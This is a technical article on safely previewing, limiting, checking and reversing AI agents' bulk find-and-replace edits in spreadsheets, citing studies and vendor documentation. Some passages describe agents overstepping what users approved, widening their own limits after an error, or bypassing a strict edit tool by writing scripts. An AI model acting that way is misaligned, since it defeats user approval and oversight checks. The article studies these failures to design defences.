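The written scope for the example workbook has an expected count of 39 cells, but a search for "hr" matches 100. An agent can find the difference with a dry run, which lists what a replacement would change without writing anything. The dry run requires one extra read of the file, and its list shows which 61 cells to leave out.

### The dry run in six steps

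1. Search every sheet, including hidden ones, without writing.
2. For each matched cell, record the address, the old content, the proposed content and the type (text, number, date or formula).
3. Group the matches by sheet, column, type and the characters around the match.
4. Compare each group with the written scope.
5. Compare the number of matched cells with the expected count.
6. Stop if the numbers differ or if a group isn't among the cells to change. Correct the search and start again.

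In pseudocode:

```text
matches = empty list
for each sheet, hidden or not:
    for each cell that is not empty:
        old = formula text, or the value if there is no formula
        if the pattern occurs in old:
            new = old with every occurrence replaced
            add sheet, address, old, new, type and the
                characters around each occurrence to matches

groups = matches with the same sheet, column, type
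         and characters around the occurrence
for each group:
    show the number of cells and one example of old and new

if any group is not listed under "Change" in the scope: stop
if the number of matched cells is not the expected count: stop
```

The dry run and the edit must match cells the same way. Suppose the agent previews with a Python script, which matches case, and then edits with Excel's Range.Replace, which may ignore case because of settings left over from an earlier search. The preview could then list 79 cells while the edit changes 100. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on approval laundering, a similar problem in agent security where the action a user approves differs from the one the agent carries out.

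An early dry run should search more broadly than the planned edit. In the example, a whole-cell search lists 35 cells, and the agent can tell that four are missing but not which four. The missing cells are the Summary formulas, which a search for "hr" anywhere in a cell would find. Other forms of the name, such as "H.R." and "Human Resources", need their own searches.

The agent should also search for the new text. In the example, this finds the five notes that already contain "people". In another workbook, it might find an existing employee number, such as People-2041, that the edit would duplicate.

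The agent should also flag any proposed content that Excel might convert to a number or date, such as 0417 or Mar-2041.

### Cells, occurrences, rows and sheets

The expected count is a number of cells, so the agent has to compare it with a count of cells. Google's example, "Googlo Shoots", has three replaced letters, all in one cell and therefore in one row of one sheet.

Counting matching rows instead of cells can hide a mistake. A case-sensitive search for "HR" on the Staff sheet matches 68 cells, of which 34 are departments and 34 are employee numbers. Each employee's number and department are in the same row, so the matches occupy only 34 rows. An agent that compared this row count with the 34 department cells in the scope would see nothing wrong.

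The number of sheets is even less useful here. If the six references to the budget sheet are on Summary, the 100 matched cells and the 39 intended cells are spread across the same three sheets, Staff, Summary and Codes.

Occurrences matter when one cell needs two different decisions. Suppose Summary also calculated the HR budget per employee:

=HR!B4/COUNTIF(Staff!C:C,"HR")

This is an intended cell, but only the second "HR", which is the department, should change. The first is the name of the budget sheet, and replacing it would break the reference. The dry run should therefore record the characters around each occurrence and group cells like this one separately.

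### Seven groups in the example

The agent should record the kinds of characters around each match, such as letters or hyphens. Recording the exact characters would put "three" and "through" in separate groups and make the list much longer. Grouping by kind sorts the 100 matches into seven groups.

| Sheet and contents | Type | Before and after the match | Cells | Example | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
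| Staff, departments | Text | Nothing, nothing | 34 | HR | Change |
| Staff, employee numbers | Text | Nothing, hyphen | 34 | HR-2041 | Keep |
| Staff, names | Text | Letter, letter | 9 | Chris | Keep |
| Staff, notes | Text | Letter, letter | 12 | three | Keep |
| Summary, counts and sums by department | Formula | Quotation mark, quotation mark | 4 | =COUNTIF(Staff!C:C,"HR") | Change |
| Summary, budget figures | Formula | Equals sign, exclamation mark | 6 | =HR!B4 | Keep |
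| Codes, keys | Text | Nothing, nothing | 1 | HR | Change |

Seven samples, one from each group, are enough to show every kind of match. The agent stops because the total is 100 instead of 39 and the scope excludes four of the groups.

The agent can see from the table that it needs the longer pattern `\bHR\b(?![-!])`, which excludes every group that should stay unchanged. A second dry run with that pattern lists 39 cells in three groups, all in scope, so the agent can proceed.

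Checking the total alone isn't enough, because errors can cancel out. Suppose the workbook also had a list of countries in which four cells contained only "HR", the code for Croatia. A whole-cell search would match those four, the 34 departments and the key in Codes. That makes 39, the expected count, even though the search includes four wrong cells and misses the four Summary formulas.

Sometimes the search correctly finds a match that the scope left out. For example, the dry run might find a fifth formula with "HR" as its criterion that the agent had overlooked. The agent should then add the formula to the scope and tell the user why the count changed. It shouldn't raise the expected count just to match the search.

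### How much a sample can miss

A random sample is much less likely than a grouped one to include rare kinds of match. If the agent picks 10 of the 100 matches at random, it misses the hidden key in Codes 90% of the time. It misses all six references to the budget sheet about 52% of the time:

90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 × 85/95 ≈ 0.52

For a 95% chance of including the key, the agent would have to sample 95 of the 100 cells.

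A random sample of 10 matches would still be enough to reject the original replacement, because 61 of the 100 cells are wrong and the sample would almost certainly include one. Sampling becomes less likely to catch an error as the search improves. Suppose the agent excludes the names, notes and employee numbers but forgets the sheet references. Six of the remaining 45 cells are wrong, and a random sample of 10 has a 20% chance of missing all of them.

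When a group of matches is too large to read in full, a random sample can give an upper bound on the likely share of faulty matches. By the rule of three, if n randomly sampled matches contain no faults, the 95% upper bound on that share is about 3/n. If a share p of the matches is faulty, the chance that all n sampled matches are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

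| Random samples without a fault | Upper bound on the share of faults | In a group of 20,000 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 2,000 cells |
| 300 | About 1% | 200 cells |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 20 cells |

The samples have to be random. The first 300 rows of a sheet may all come from the same year or office.

Sampling is not enough if a single wrong cell could do serious harm. The agent should read every match in formulas, lookup keys and identifiers unless the scope already excludes the whole group. It should also read every match in free text if the search term can have two meanings. "Moved to HR in May" and "Resting HR of 60" would be in the same group because both have a space on each side of "HR", but only the first refers to the department. A sample of matches also can't show which intended cells the search missed.

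Under these rules, a person can check all 39 changes in the example by reading six lines. One line represents the 34 department cells, because a script can confirm that each contains exactly "HR". The other five lines show the four Summary formulas and the key in Codes.

### Research on grouping matches for people

In 2001, Robert Miller and Brad Myers introduced outlier finding to help people check matches. It highlights the matches that look least like the rest, because these are more likely to be errors. The software gives each match a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it comes just before a number, and uses them to find the unusual matches. It generates these features from a library of text patterns and from the matched text itself.

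In the example workbook, checking only the unusual matches could miss the 34 employee numbers, which should not change but form one of the two largest groups. The smallest group contains only the key in Codes, which should change.

In *Cluster-Based Find and Replace* (2004), Miller and Marshall adapted the method to show all the matches. Their software groups matches with identical features into clusters, lists the largest clusters first and lets the user replace a whole cluster at once. They hoped to avoid both the precise search pattern that Replace All requires and the tedium of confirming each match, which leads users to start pressing Yes without thinking.

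They tested the software with 16 people who were familiar with find and replace. Each person did four tasks, two with the clusters and two with an ordinary dialog modeled on those in Microsoft Word and Notepad. When participants thought they had finished, the researchers compared the result with the correct document. If it contained errors, participants had to keep working without being told where the errors were. The times in the table are median times to reach a correct result, in minutes and seconds. The error rates are the share of first results with at least one error.

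| Task | Time, ordinary dialog | Time, clusters | Errors, ordinary dialog | Errors, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change "M" to "Monday", but only in exam dates | 8:29 | 2:58 | 71% | 13% |
| Replace question marks with apostrophes or quotation marks where needed | 4:27 | 10:05 | 25% | 38% |
| Remove the asterisk from "figure*", except in two commands | 4:43 | 3:29 | 50% | 38% |
| Change "labor" to "labour", but not in "elaborate" or "laboratory" | 4:57 | 5:21 | 63% | 63% |

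Only three of the differences were statistically significant. The clusters made people faster and more accurate on the exam schedule, but slower on the question marks. Each figure is based on seven or eight people, so 71% is five of seven and 13% is one of eight. Miller and Marshall concluded that clusters may improve speed on some tasks but not accuracy.

The method suited the exam schedule because the software grouped the best ordinary search's 97 matches into 11 clusters. It did not suit replacing the question marks, because people had to read the whole sentence to choose the right replacement, and the software made it hard to find a match in the document. A spreadsheet preview should therefore show the whole cell and its column header, not just the matched characters.

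Early versions of the software described each cluster by its features, such as "just before Punctuation". Users found these descriptions unreadable and didn't understand the confidence ratings. Miller and Marshall decided that the best description of a cluster was its members. For the same reason, "HR-2041 → People-2041, 34 cells" is clearer to a user than "text followed by a hyphen".

Nearly all users also tried to select exactly the right matches before pressing Replace, instead of deciding and replacing one cluster at a time. A complete preview followed by a single edit fits this preference.

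The clusters themselves may not have caused the improvement, since the software also showed all the matches in one list. In a pilot study with 13 people, a version with a plain list took about as long as the ordinary dialog, and the clusters were faster, but none of the differences were significant. The clusters also couldn't help with text that the search had missed.

*Flexfind* describes a free Excel add-in of the same name that lists every location where it finds the search text and replaces the text only in the items the user selects. The user can also confirm each occurrence separately, even when several are in the same cell. This would solve the problem with the budget-per-employee formula, where only the second "HR" should change.

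The add-in also searches places that a dry run through the cells would miss, including charts, headers and footers, validation rules, named ranges, pivot tables and macros. If Summary had a chart titled "HR headcount", replacing text in cells could leave the old name in the chart's title. Recent versions of FlexFind remember the search settings and scope between sessions, so a user should check them before each search, as with Excel's own dialog.

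### What current products show before they write

Four widely available assistants differ in what they show or ask before editing a spreadsheet. Their makers' documentation describes plans, warnings and previews, but no list or count of the cells a bulk replacement would match.

| Product | Before it writes | What else the user can request or choose |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Excel | Warns before overwriting existing data; asks for confirmation of risky operations | Specific instructions about what to change |
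| ChatGPT for Excel | Asks for permission, according to the launch announcement | An outline of the sheets and ranges it will change |
| Copilot in Excel | Edits directly by default | Plan mode, which presents a plan to confirm |
| Gemini in Sheets | Shows a card with details of the proposed action, and waits for the user to click Apply | A plan to review, for edits to a whole spreadsheet |

Claude's warning about overwriting could apply to a bulk replacement, because every match already contains data, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether the warning lists the cells. The add-in also shows confirmation pop-ups for INDIRECT and for functions that fetch outside data, run code or open files, but Anthropic's list doesn't include find and replace. Claude highlights the cells it has changed, which helps the user only after the edit.

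OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026) promises that ChatGPT asks for permission before changing a workbook, so that users can review each step. The help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, doesn't mention this permission step, but it advises users to request a plan before big edits and suggests the wording "Before editing, outline exactly which tabs/ranges you'll modify." For the HR request, the outline could reveal a planned change to the employee number column, but it might not reveal a problem on Summary, where four formulas should change and six should not. The add-in's marketplace listing, OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, warns that it may make unintended edits or delete content if a request is unclear.

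Copilot opens in edit mode, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*. It makes a step-by-step plan and carries it out in the workbook while the user watches and can press Stop. A bulk replacement can finish before anyone reacts, so the Stop button offers little protection. In plan mode, the user confirms the approach first, and in chat mode Copilot doesn't edit the workbook. A user could therefore ask for the list of matches in chat mode, then switch to edit mode.

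Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* warns that anyone with access to the file can see Copilot's changes once they are saved. Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* recommends naming the columns or ranges Copilot should work with, and turning off autosave to experiment without saving the changes automatically.

Gemini has the clearest documented preview for single actions, including find and replace. Google says an "Action preview card" appears before each action, but describes its contents only as "details of the proposed action". If the card shows only the old text, the new text and the sheet, users can't tell from it whether the replacement matches 39 cells or 100.

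Vendors' sample prompts show why counting matches first would help. Google (2025) suggests asking Gemini to "Replace 'Software' and 'Web Hosting' with 'IT Services' everywhere on the sheet." If the replacement accepted partial matches, a supplier named Northgate Software would become Northgate IT Services. Another sample prompt changes every "Grass" to "Grass court", which could turn an existing "Grass court" into "Grass court court".

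Gemini may ask questions and then presents a plan for edits to a whole spreadsheet, according to Google's *Build or edit entire spreadsheets with Gemini in Sheets*. As with Copilot's plan mode, the user can correct a mistaken approach, but the plan may not show which cells a search will match.

Until products provide such a list, users can ask for one: "Before you change anything, list every cell that contains HR, including on hidden sheets, grouped by column, with a count for each group." The agent should produce the list with a search tool or a script, because the model may miss cells if it compiles the list by reading the workbook.

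### Whether people read long previews

A preview only helps if somebody reads it, and research on other kinds of approval suggests that many people won't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarizes older findings that few users pay attention to or understand the permission screens shown when they install an app, and that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look familiar. The effect of a warning depends strongly on its design.

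Approving an agent's actions can become a habit in the same way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Its findings also suggest that permission is the wrong test for a bulk replacement, because an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond what the user intended. A user who lets an agent edit the workbook has permitted it to change the employee numbers as well as the departments.

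Some approval prompts are hard to judge even after careful reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports involving agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action had been approved automatically, often because the user had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, because such prompts show a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems.

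A prompt that showed only the replace command would have the same problem. In Office Scripts, changing a single setting can switch a command from accepting partial matches to requiring whole-cell matches, which in the example reduces the number of matching cells from 100 to 35. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most informative prompts show either a plan or the differences between the old and new content. Most prompts in current products show a raw command on one line.

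Long previews also cause problems. The best measurements of this come from code review, where programmers check each other's changes file by file. In an experiment in *First Come First Served* (2022), developers had 64% lower odds of finding a defect when it was in the file shown last. If a reviewer would otherwise have a 50% chance of finding the defect, that lowers the chance to about 26%.

*Does Order Matter?* (2026) found that each additional file in a change lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. Ten more files would lower those odds by about 60%. Files near the top of the list received more comments, but this didn't guarantee a better review, since over 57% of those files later needed a bug fix.

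None of these studies tested previews of a bulk replacement, and spreadsheet users checking a list of cells may behave differently from programmers reviewing code. The studies still give good reason not to show a user 100 separate lines or ask for 100 confirmations. But fewer prompts aren't automatically safer. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents found that users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an automated review they can't inspect.

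A grouped preview needs only one approval. The agent can check all 100 matches itself and show the user the groups, starting with the ones easiest to overlook or most likely to need a decision. In the example, the hidden key in Codes and the four Summary formulas would come first, then the department column. The employee numbers and the references to the budget sheet would follow as cells to keep, with the names and notes last. If the user stops reading early, they will miss the names and notes, which the agent won't change.

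## Edit tools that limit a replacement

A user can approve 39 changes and still get 100 if the agent runs a broader search than the one it previewed. The editing tool can prevent this by checking the request before writing anything. The checks are ordinary code, so they work the same way whether or not the model has understood the task. Coding agents already use text-editing tools with such checks.

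### One match or an error

The edit tool in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, takes an old string and a new one. *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the tool's description. The edit fails if the old string isn't in the file or occurs more than once. In the second case, the agent can add surrounding text to the old string until it matches only one place, or set the replaceAll option to change every occurrence.

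If a spreadsheet tool had the same default, trying to replace "HR" in the example workbook would produce an error instead of a damaged file. But the agent can turn off this protection by setting replaceAll, which the description recommends for renaming. The HR request is a renaming, so an agent that followed this advice would change all 79 cells with a capital "HR", including the 34 employee numbers.

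### Expected counts and surrounding text

An edit tool can require an agent to state how many replacements it expects, which is harder to do without thinking than choosing a replace-all option. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) built agents that keep private notes, such as the secret word in a game. The agents' replace tool changes one occurrence by default. To change more, the agent has to give the number in a parameter called expected_replacements, and the edit fails if the actual number is different. An agent that expected 39 replacements of "HR" in the example would get an error, because "HR" occurs more than 39 times.

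The agent can also specify text that must come directly before or after each match. If it requires a quotation mark on each side, "HR" matches the criteria in the four Summary formulas but not the reference in =HR!B4. The department cells need a whole-cell match instead, because they contain only "HR".

Baldelli and colleagues let a deletion match part of a line only if the text to delete has eight or more characters. Shorter text must match the whole line, which prevents accidental broad deletions. Under a similar rule for cells, "HR" would match only the 35 cells that contain nothing else. The rule helps less with longer words. "Software" has eight letters, so replacing it could still rename the supplier Northgate Software.

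*UltraX* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that cleans web text for training language models and has a stricter rule for where a replacement can be made. A small model proposes each replacement with a line number, the old text and the new text, and the software discards the replacement unless the old text appears exactly once in that line.

The equivalent rule for a spreadsheet would require a cell address and text that occurs only once in that cell. The agent could still make the 34 identical department changes, which a rule of one match per file would block. In the formula =HR!B4/COUNTIF(Staff!C:C,"HR"), where only the second "HR" should change, the tool would reject "HR" as ambiguous, and the agent would have to include the quotation marks in its search text.

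When UltraX discards a doubtful replacement, it still carries out the others. That suits its purpose, because a missed edit leaves only a little clutter in one of millions of documents. In the example workbook, discarding the edit to the key in Codes while making the others would cause all 34 cost-centre lookups to fail. A spreadsheet tool should therefore cancel every replacement if any one is doubtful.

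UltraX cancels all edits to a document if the model proposes the same replacement more than 30 times, a possible sign that the model is stuck in a loop. It makes an exception for text that occurs that often, because otherwise the limit would block the 34 department changes. A fixed limit can't distinguish a large correct edit from a large mistake, so the tool needs an expected count for each job.

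### Tools that accept looser matches

Strict matching often fails because models misquote the text they want to change. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent whose first edit tool tried an exact match and then a match that ignored surrounding spaces. That tool was the largest source of "content not found" errors. Models got the indentation wrong, for example, or reconstructed code from memory instead of copying it.

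Bui replaced the two steps with nine. The tool starts with an exact match, then ignores differences in spacing, indentation and special characters. Some of the later steps find a block by its first and last lines and score the similarity of the text between them. The tool stops at the first step that succeeds. According to Bui, this resolved the vast majority of edit failures.

When a strict edit tool fails to find the text, the agent gets an error and can try again, whereas a loose tool can match the wrong text and still report success. OpenDev allows differences in how the old text is written, but it limits this risk by rejecting an edit with several possible matches.

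Loose matching is riskier in spreadsheets than in code. A block of code may be several lines long, with few others like it, but cells are short and many are nearly identical. For example, the employee numbers HR-2041 and HR-2014 score about 0.86 out of 1 on SequenceMatcher, a Python similarity measure that OpenDev uses in one of its steps. A spreadsheet tool that compared whole cells with this measure could confuse the two numbers. OpenDev wouldn't, because it applies the measure only to text between matching first and last lines.

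Loose matching is also less necessary when a spreadsheet tool writes, because the tool can store each cell's exact content during the preview. It is more useful during the search, where it can find a department cell with a stray space after "HR". The agent can then decide whether to add that cell to the list.

### A tool that writes only to approved cells

The safest way to carry out an approved preview is to write to the cells on its list, without searching again. Search settings left over from an earlier job then have no effect. The following definition combines this with the checks from the text-editing tools:

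```text
write_approved_cells

groups: one or more, each with
    range       a sheet and range, such as Staff!C:C  (required)
    match       "whole cell" or "part of cell"        (required)
    old_text    the text to replace                   (required)
    new_text    the replacement                       (required)
    formulas    may this group change formulas?       (default: no)
    cells       address and full old content of each  (required)
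hidden_sheets   hidden sheets it may change, by name  (default: none)
expected_count  number of cells in all groups         (required)

Before writing, check that:
  1. every cell is in its group's range
  2. every cell still has its old content
  3. old_text is the whole cell, or occurs exactly once in it,
     as "match" requires
  4. the request allows every formula and hidden sheet on the list
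  5. the number of different cells equals expected_count

If any check fails, write nothing and list the cells that failed.
```

For the HR request, the agent would send three groups, name Codes as a hidden sheet and give an expected count of 39.

| Range | Match | Old text | New text | Formulas | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff!C:C | Whole cell | HR | People | No | 34 |
| Summary!B:B | Part of cell | "HR" | "People" | Yes | 4 |
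| Codes!A:A | Whole cell | HR | People | No | 1 |

All five checks pass, and the tool changes the 39 intended cells. The next table shows what would stop the edit.

| What goes wrong | Why the tool writes nothing |
|---|---|
| The agent adds the 34 employee numbers to the first group | They are outside column C, "HR" isn't their whole content, and the count is 73 |
| The agent adds the six references to the budget sheet to the second group | They don't contain "HR" in quotation marks, and the count is 45 |
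| The agent forgets to name Codes as a hidden sheet | The request doesn't allow changes there |
| A colleague moves an employee from HR to Finance after the preview | One cell no longer has its old content |
| The agent sends the same request twice | After the first run, none of the cells has its old content |

Without the check on old content, the tool would overwrite "Finance" with "People" in the fourth case. The check also makes it safe to repeat a request after a lost response, even if the new name contains the old one.

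Cancelling the whole edit is important because a partial edit, like a filtered one, can leave believable headcounts under both names. The tool should finish all its checks before the first write. If it edits a file, it can make the changes in a copy and replace the original only when the copy is complete.

A cell's old content doesn't always identify the right row. Suppose the user wants the new name only for HR staff in London, and somebody sorts the sheet after the preview. A cell on the list may still contain "HR" but now belong to an employee in Paris. For such edits, the list should include each row's employee number, and the tool should check both the number and the old content.

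OpenDev has a broader safeguard that rejects an edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it. This would catch the sorting, but it would also block the edit whenever a colleague changed an unrelated cell. In a workbook that several people use at once, the agent might have to start again many times.

Writing from a list can also miss cells. If a colleague adds an HR employee after the preview, the new row isn't on the list, and none of the five checks would detect the omission. The agent can reduce this risk by repeating the dry run just before it writes.

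### Habits from other tasks

Some agents save instructions that worked in one task, often called skills, and reuse them later. A skill for editing documents might say to use Replace All with "Current selection only" unticked. That is right when a word should change throughout a letter, because ticking the box would limit the replacement to any text still selected from earlier work.

Habitually leaving the "Current selection only" box unticked in LibreOffice Calc is hazardous. If a user selects the department column and asks the agent to change "HR" there, a replacement with the box unticked and Calc's other defaults unchanged would change 89 cells on the Staff sheet instead of 34. A tool that requires a range makes the agent choose one for each job, so an instruction saved from another task can't widen the edit unnoticed.

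### Who sets the limits

An agent that sets its own limits can also change them. If it gets an error because it expected 39 cells and listed 73, it may correct the list, or it may resend the request with wider ranges and an expected count of 73. Like the replaceAll option in OpenCode, this limit catches accidents but doesn't stop a model that is sure it is right.

To enforce the limits, the software around the model should store the list when the user approves it. The agent would then send only a reference to the stored list, and any change to the list would need a new approval. The model would also not have to copy out 39 addresses and their contents, a method that would become impractical for an edit with 20,000 cells.

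A stored list doesn't correct a bad decision. If the user approves a list that includes the employee numbers, the tool will change them.

### The measured effect of spreadsheet tools

Chi and colleagues measured the effect of giving a spreadsheet agent specialized tools as well as code. The tools can find, inspect and fill cells, clear a range, and delete rows or columns, but there is no find-and-replace tool. The agent can make up to 20 read-only calls at once, but it must make changes one call at a time.

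They tested a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on the 912 tasks in SpreadsheetBench.

| Setup | Tasks solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Model without the spreadsheet instructions | 12.0% |
| With instructions to inspect, edit and verify | 15.6% |
| With six specialized tools as well | 19.3% |
| After further training with these tools | 23.4% |

The six tools therefore added 3.7 percentage points before any training. Chi and colleagues also describe a task in which the model had to use a script to delete every column whose header contained "/description". The script deleted each column as soon as it found a match, which moved the later columns left, so it skipped some columns or deleted the wrong ones. A dedicated tool avoids this by deleting the columns at once after the agent has identified them all.

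These results support giving small models specialized tools, since they have the most trouble writing reliable spreadsheet code. They don't show that the tools prevent overbroad edits, because SpreadsheetBench scores only the target cells.

### The cost of extra failures

Strict tools are harder to use, and weaker models may not use them well. Baldelli and colleagues compared agents that rewrote their notes in full with agents that edited them using patch and replace tools. Each agent played 50 games of Hangman and passed a game if it stayed consistent about its secret word. When a fixed process updated the notes after every turn, the smallest model passed 76% of games with full rewriting and 30% with the patch and replace tools. The largest model passed all its games with both methods.

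When the agents decided when to update their notes, the largest model did better with the precise tools, at 92% compared with 78%. The test doesn't measure wrong edits, and the notes were usually under 100 tokens long, so they were easy to rewrite, while a whole workbook would be much harder. The results suggest that developers should test a strict tool with the model that will use it, especially if that model is small.

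Better error messages may reduce failed attempts. Ravichandran and colleagues had an AI system study records of earlier conversations and improve the tools that customer service agents use. On telecom tasks, success rose from 29.5% to 36.8% when the system could change both the tools' code and their descriptions. When it could change only the descriptions, success was 31.2%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The full method produced no clear gain on airline or retail tasks, so the benefit depends on what is wrong with the original tools.

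One airline task shows how a tool's response can prevent a mistake. A customer claimed to have booked 10 hours earlier and demanded a full refund. The original lookup tool returned the booking date, but the agent still accepted the claim and cancelled the reservation. When an improved tool also calculated that about 321 hours had passed and that the booking was outside the 24-hour limit, the agent refused.

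An edit tool can similarly show the agent which cells caused a mismatch. The message "Expected 39 cells, received 73; 34 are in Staff column A, outside the approved range" identifies the employee numbers as the problem, while "Count mismatch" gives the agent little information. The message shouldn't suggest raising the expected count, because that would give the agent an easy way to bypass the check.

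### Scripts that bypass the tool

An agent can bypass all of these limits if it can write a script that opens the workbook and replaces "HR" everywhere. Many spreadsheet agents can run code, including the one Chi and colleagues tested. An agent that gets repeated errors from a strict tool has a reason to try a script.

Bui instructs the OpenDev agent to use the edit tool instead of sed or awk, two command-line programs that can replace text in files. The model may not follow this instruction. OpenDev also supports hooks, programs that run before a tool call and can block it or change its settings, for example by adding a dry-run option. A hook could block known commands for editing files, but recognizing every script that might write to a workbook would be hard.

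Controlling access to the file is more reliable. OpenDev does something similar in its planning mode, which provides only read-only tools. A spreadsheet agent could run code on a copy of the workbook, while only the edit tool has permission to change the original. The agent could still use scripts to search and count, but a script that replaced every "HR" would damage only the copy.

This restriction also blocks legitimate edits that the tool doesn't support, such as creating a chart or changing a page layout. Developers can add tools for common edits. For the rest, they can let a script edit the copy, then have the software compare it with the original and accept the result only if every difference is on the approved list.

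## Checking the result and undoing a replacement

To check a bulk replacement, an agent needs a copy of the workbook saved just before the edit. Comparing the two files shows every cell that changed, including any that a script changed without using the edit tool. The agent can then run six checks in this order:

1. Count the cells whose stored content changed, and compare the number with the expected count.
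2. Compare the addresses of those cells with the approved list, and their new content with the preview.
3. Search every sheet for the old text, including hidden sheets, and explain each cell that still contains it.
4. Recalculate the workbook and look for errors that the copy doesn't have.
5. Compare the totals and other results that the scope lists as staying the same.
6. Look for formulas that now return zero but didn't before.

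The comparison should also cover sheet names and visibility. Comparing only the cells would miss a hidden sheet that became visible, as happened with Codex in Wu and Wu's test.

The last three checks need up-to-date results. openpyxl doesn't calculate formulas, so an agent that edited the file with a script has to open the file in a program such as Excel or LibreOffice before running them. Excel can also show old results if its calculation setting is Manual. Microsoft supports Copilot's editing only when the setting is Automatic, but other agents may have to check the setting themselves.

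### The checks on two faulty edits

The table shows what the checks find in the example workbook after a correct edit and after two faulty ones.

| Check | Correct edit | All 100 matches replaced | Only the 34 department cells replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells changed | 39 | 100 | 34 |
| Addresses | All on the list, none missing | 61 not on the list | 5 on the list unchanged |
| Cells that still contain "hr" | 61, all explained | 0 | 66, of which 5 have no explanation |
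| New errors | None | 6 budget formulas | 34 cost-centre lookups |
| Results that should stay the same | Same | Headcounts the same, budget figures missing | HR's headcount and totals drop to 0, cost centres missing |
| New zeros | None | None | 4 Summary formulas |

When the agent replaces all 100 matches, checking the formula results reveals only the six broken references to the budget sheet. The other 55 wrong changes are in employee numbers, names and notes, which no formula in the workbook uses. An agent that looked only for formula errors could repair the six references and leave the other 55 mistakes in place, including "Chris" changed to "CPeopleis".

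In this case, 61 cells should still contain "hr" after the replacement, so a search that finds none means the replacement went too far, though it could be mistaken for success. The agent should work out in advance how many cells will keep the old text, just as it does for the cells that will change.

The edit to the department column fails every check only because the scope was right. If the agent had overlooked the Summary formulas and the key in Codes when it wrote the scope, the expected count would have been 34 and the approved list would have contained the 34 cells the edit changed, so the count and the addresses would have matched. The 34 errors and four zeros would still have appeared, and the agent would still have had to explain why four formulas and a lookup key contained "HR".

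Comparing results with the saved copy also catches failures that produce neither an error nor a zero, such as an approximate lookup that returns the wrong cost centre.

None of the checks covers other workbooks that look up "HR" in this one.

### Why a matching count proves little

As in the dry run, errors can cancel out in the total:

cells changed = intended cells − missed cells + wrong cells

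Suppose the agent changes the employee number HR-2041 by mistake and misses the key in Codes. It has still changed the expected 39 cells, and precision and recall are both 38 ÷ 39, or about 97%. But payroll can't find one employee, and all 34 cost-centre lookups fail. The count would also be 39 if the agent changed the 34 employee numbers and five notes but none of the cells it was supposed to change.

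A mismatched count is more informative than a matching one because it means either the edit or the expected count is wrong. An agent can therefore use the count to reject an edit quickly, but it needs to check the addresses of the changed cells and their new content before accepting one.

### Why replacing "People" with "HR" doesn't undo the edit

Suppose the agent has replaced all 100 matches and tries to reverse the edit by replacing every "People" with "HR", ignoring case. The search now matches 105 cells, because five notes already contained "people".

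| Cell | Original | After the edit | After the reverse replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | HR | People | HR |
| Employee number | HR-2041 | People-2041 | HR-2041 |
| Employee's name | Chris | CPeopleis | CHRis |
| Note with "three" | three | tPeopleee | tHRee |
| Note with "people" | people | people | HR |

The reverse replacement restores 79 cells. It leaves the nine names and 12 notes with capital letters they didn't originally have, and it introduces errors into the five notes that the first edit didn't change. Matching case would protect lowercase "people", but it wouldn't turn "CHRis" back into "Chris".

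Running the reverse replacement isn't safe even when the original edit was correct. If the agent changes only the 39 intended cells, the reverse replacement changes those cells and the five notes, 44 in all.

A replacement can turn different old contents into the same new text. If some headings in a set of accounts already contained 2026 before the agent changed 2025 to 2026, searching afterwards cannot separate them from the headings the agent changed.

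Conversions also lose information. If removing "HR-" from HR-0417 leaves the number 417, there is no old or new text left to search for, and putting "HR-" back gives HR-417. If Excel has turned Mar-2041 into a date, a search for "Mar" may find nothing, because the formula bar shows something like 3/1/2041.

### Restoring from a copy or a log

A saved copy contains everything that was in the workbook before the edit, including sheet names, formats and hidden sheets. However, restoring it discards any work people have done since.

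A log of old contents by address lets the agent restore only the cells it changed. Excel's own Undo seems to work on the same principle. Rubberduck VBA's *Undoing and Redoing Stuff* (2025) describes each entry in the Undo list as an object that represents one action and presumably records the initial state of the cells involved. For a replacement, a log could look like this:

```text
Sheet    Cell  Type     Old content               New content
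Staff    C2    Text     HR                        People
Summary  B2    Formula  =COUNTIF(Staff!C:C,"HR")  =COUNTIF(Staff!C:C,"People")
Codes    A3    Text     HR                        People
```

Before restoring a cell, the agent should check that it still contains the new content recorded in the log. If somebody has changed it since, the agent should leave it and tell the user. Recording the type lets the agent write 0417 back as text instead of the number 417. As with the approved list, each log line also needs the employee number if somebody may have moved the rows.

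The approved list from the preview has the addresses and old contents, so it can serve as the log if the edit went as planned. If it didn't, the list omits the cells that need attention, so the agent should build the log by comparing the edited workbook with the saved copy.

The agent can use that comparison to repair both faulty edits without starting again. After replacing all 100 matches, it restores the 61 cells that aren't on the approved list. In the department column, it makes the five missing changes.

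### What Undo covers

Whether a user can reverse a replacement with Undo depends on what made the change.

| What made the change | Can Undo reverse it? |
|---|---|
| VBA macro | No |
| Office Script | No |
| Excel add-in, such as Claude for Excel | Usually |
| Copilot in Excel | Yes |
| Script that edits the file outside Excel | No |
| Gemini in Google Sheets, single actions | Yes, until the user makes further changes |
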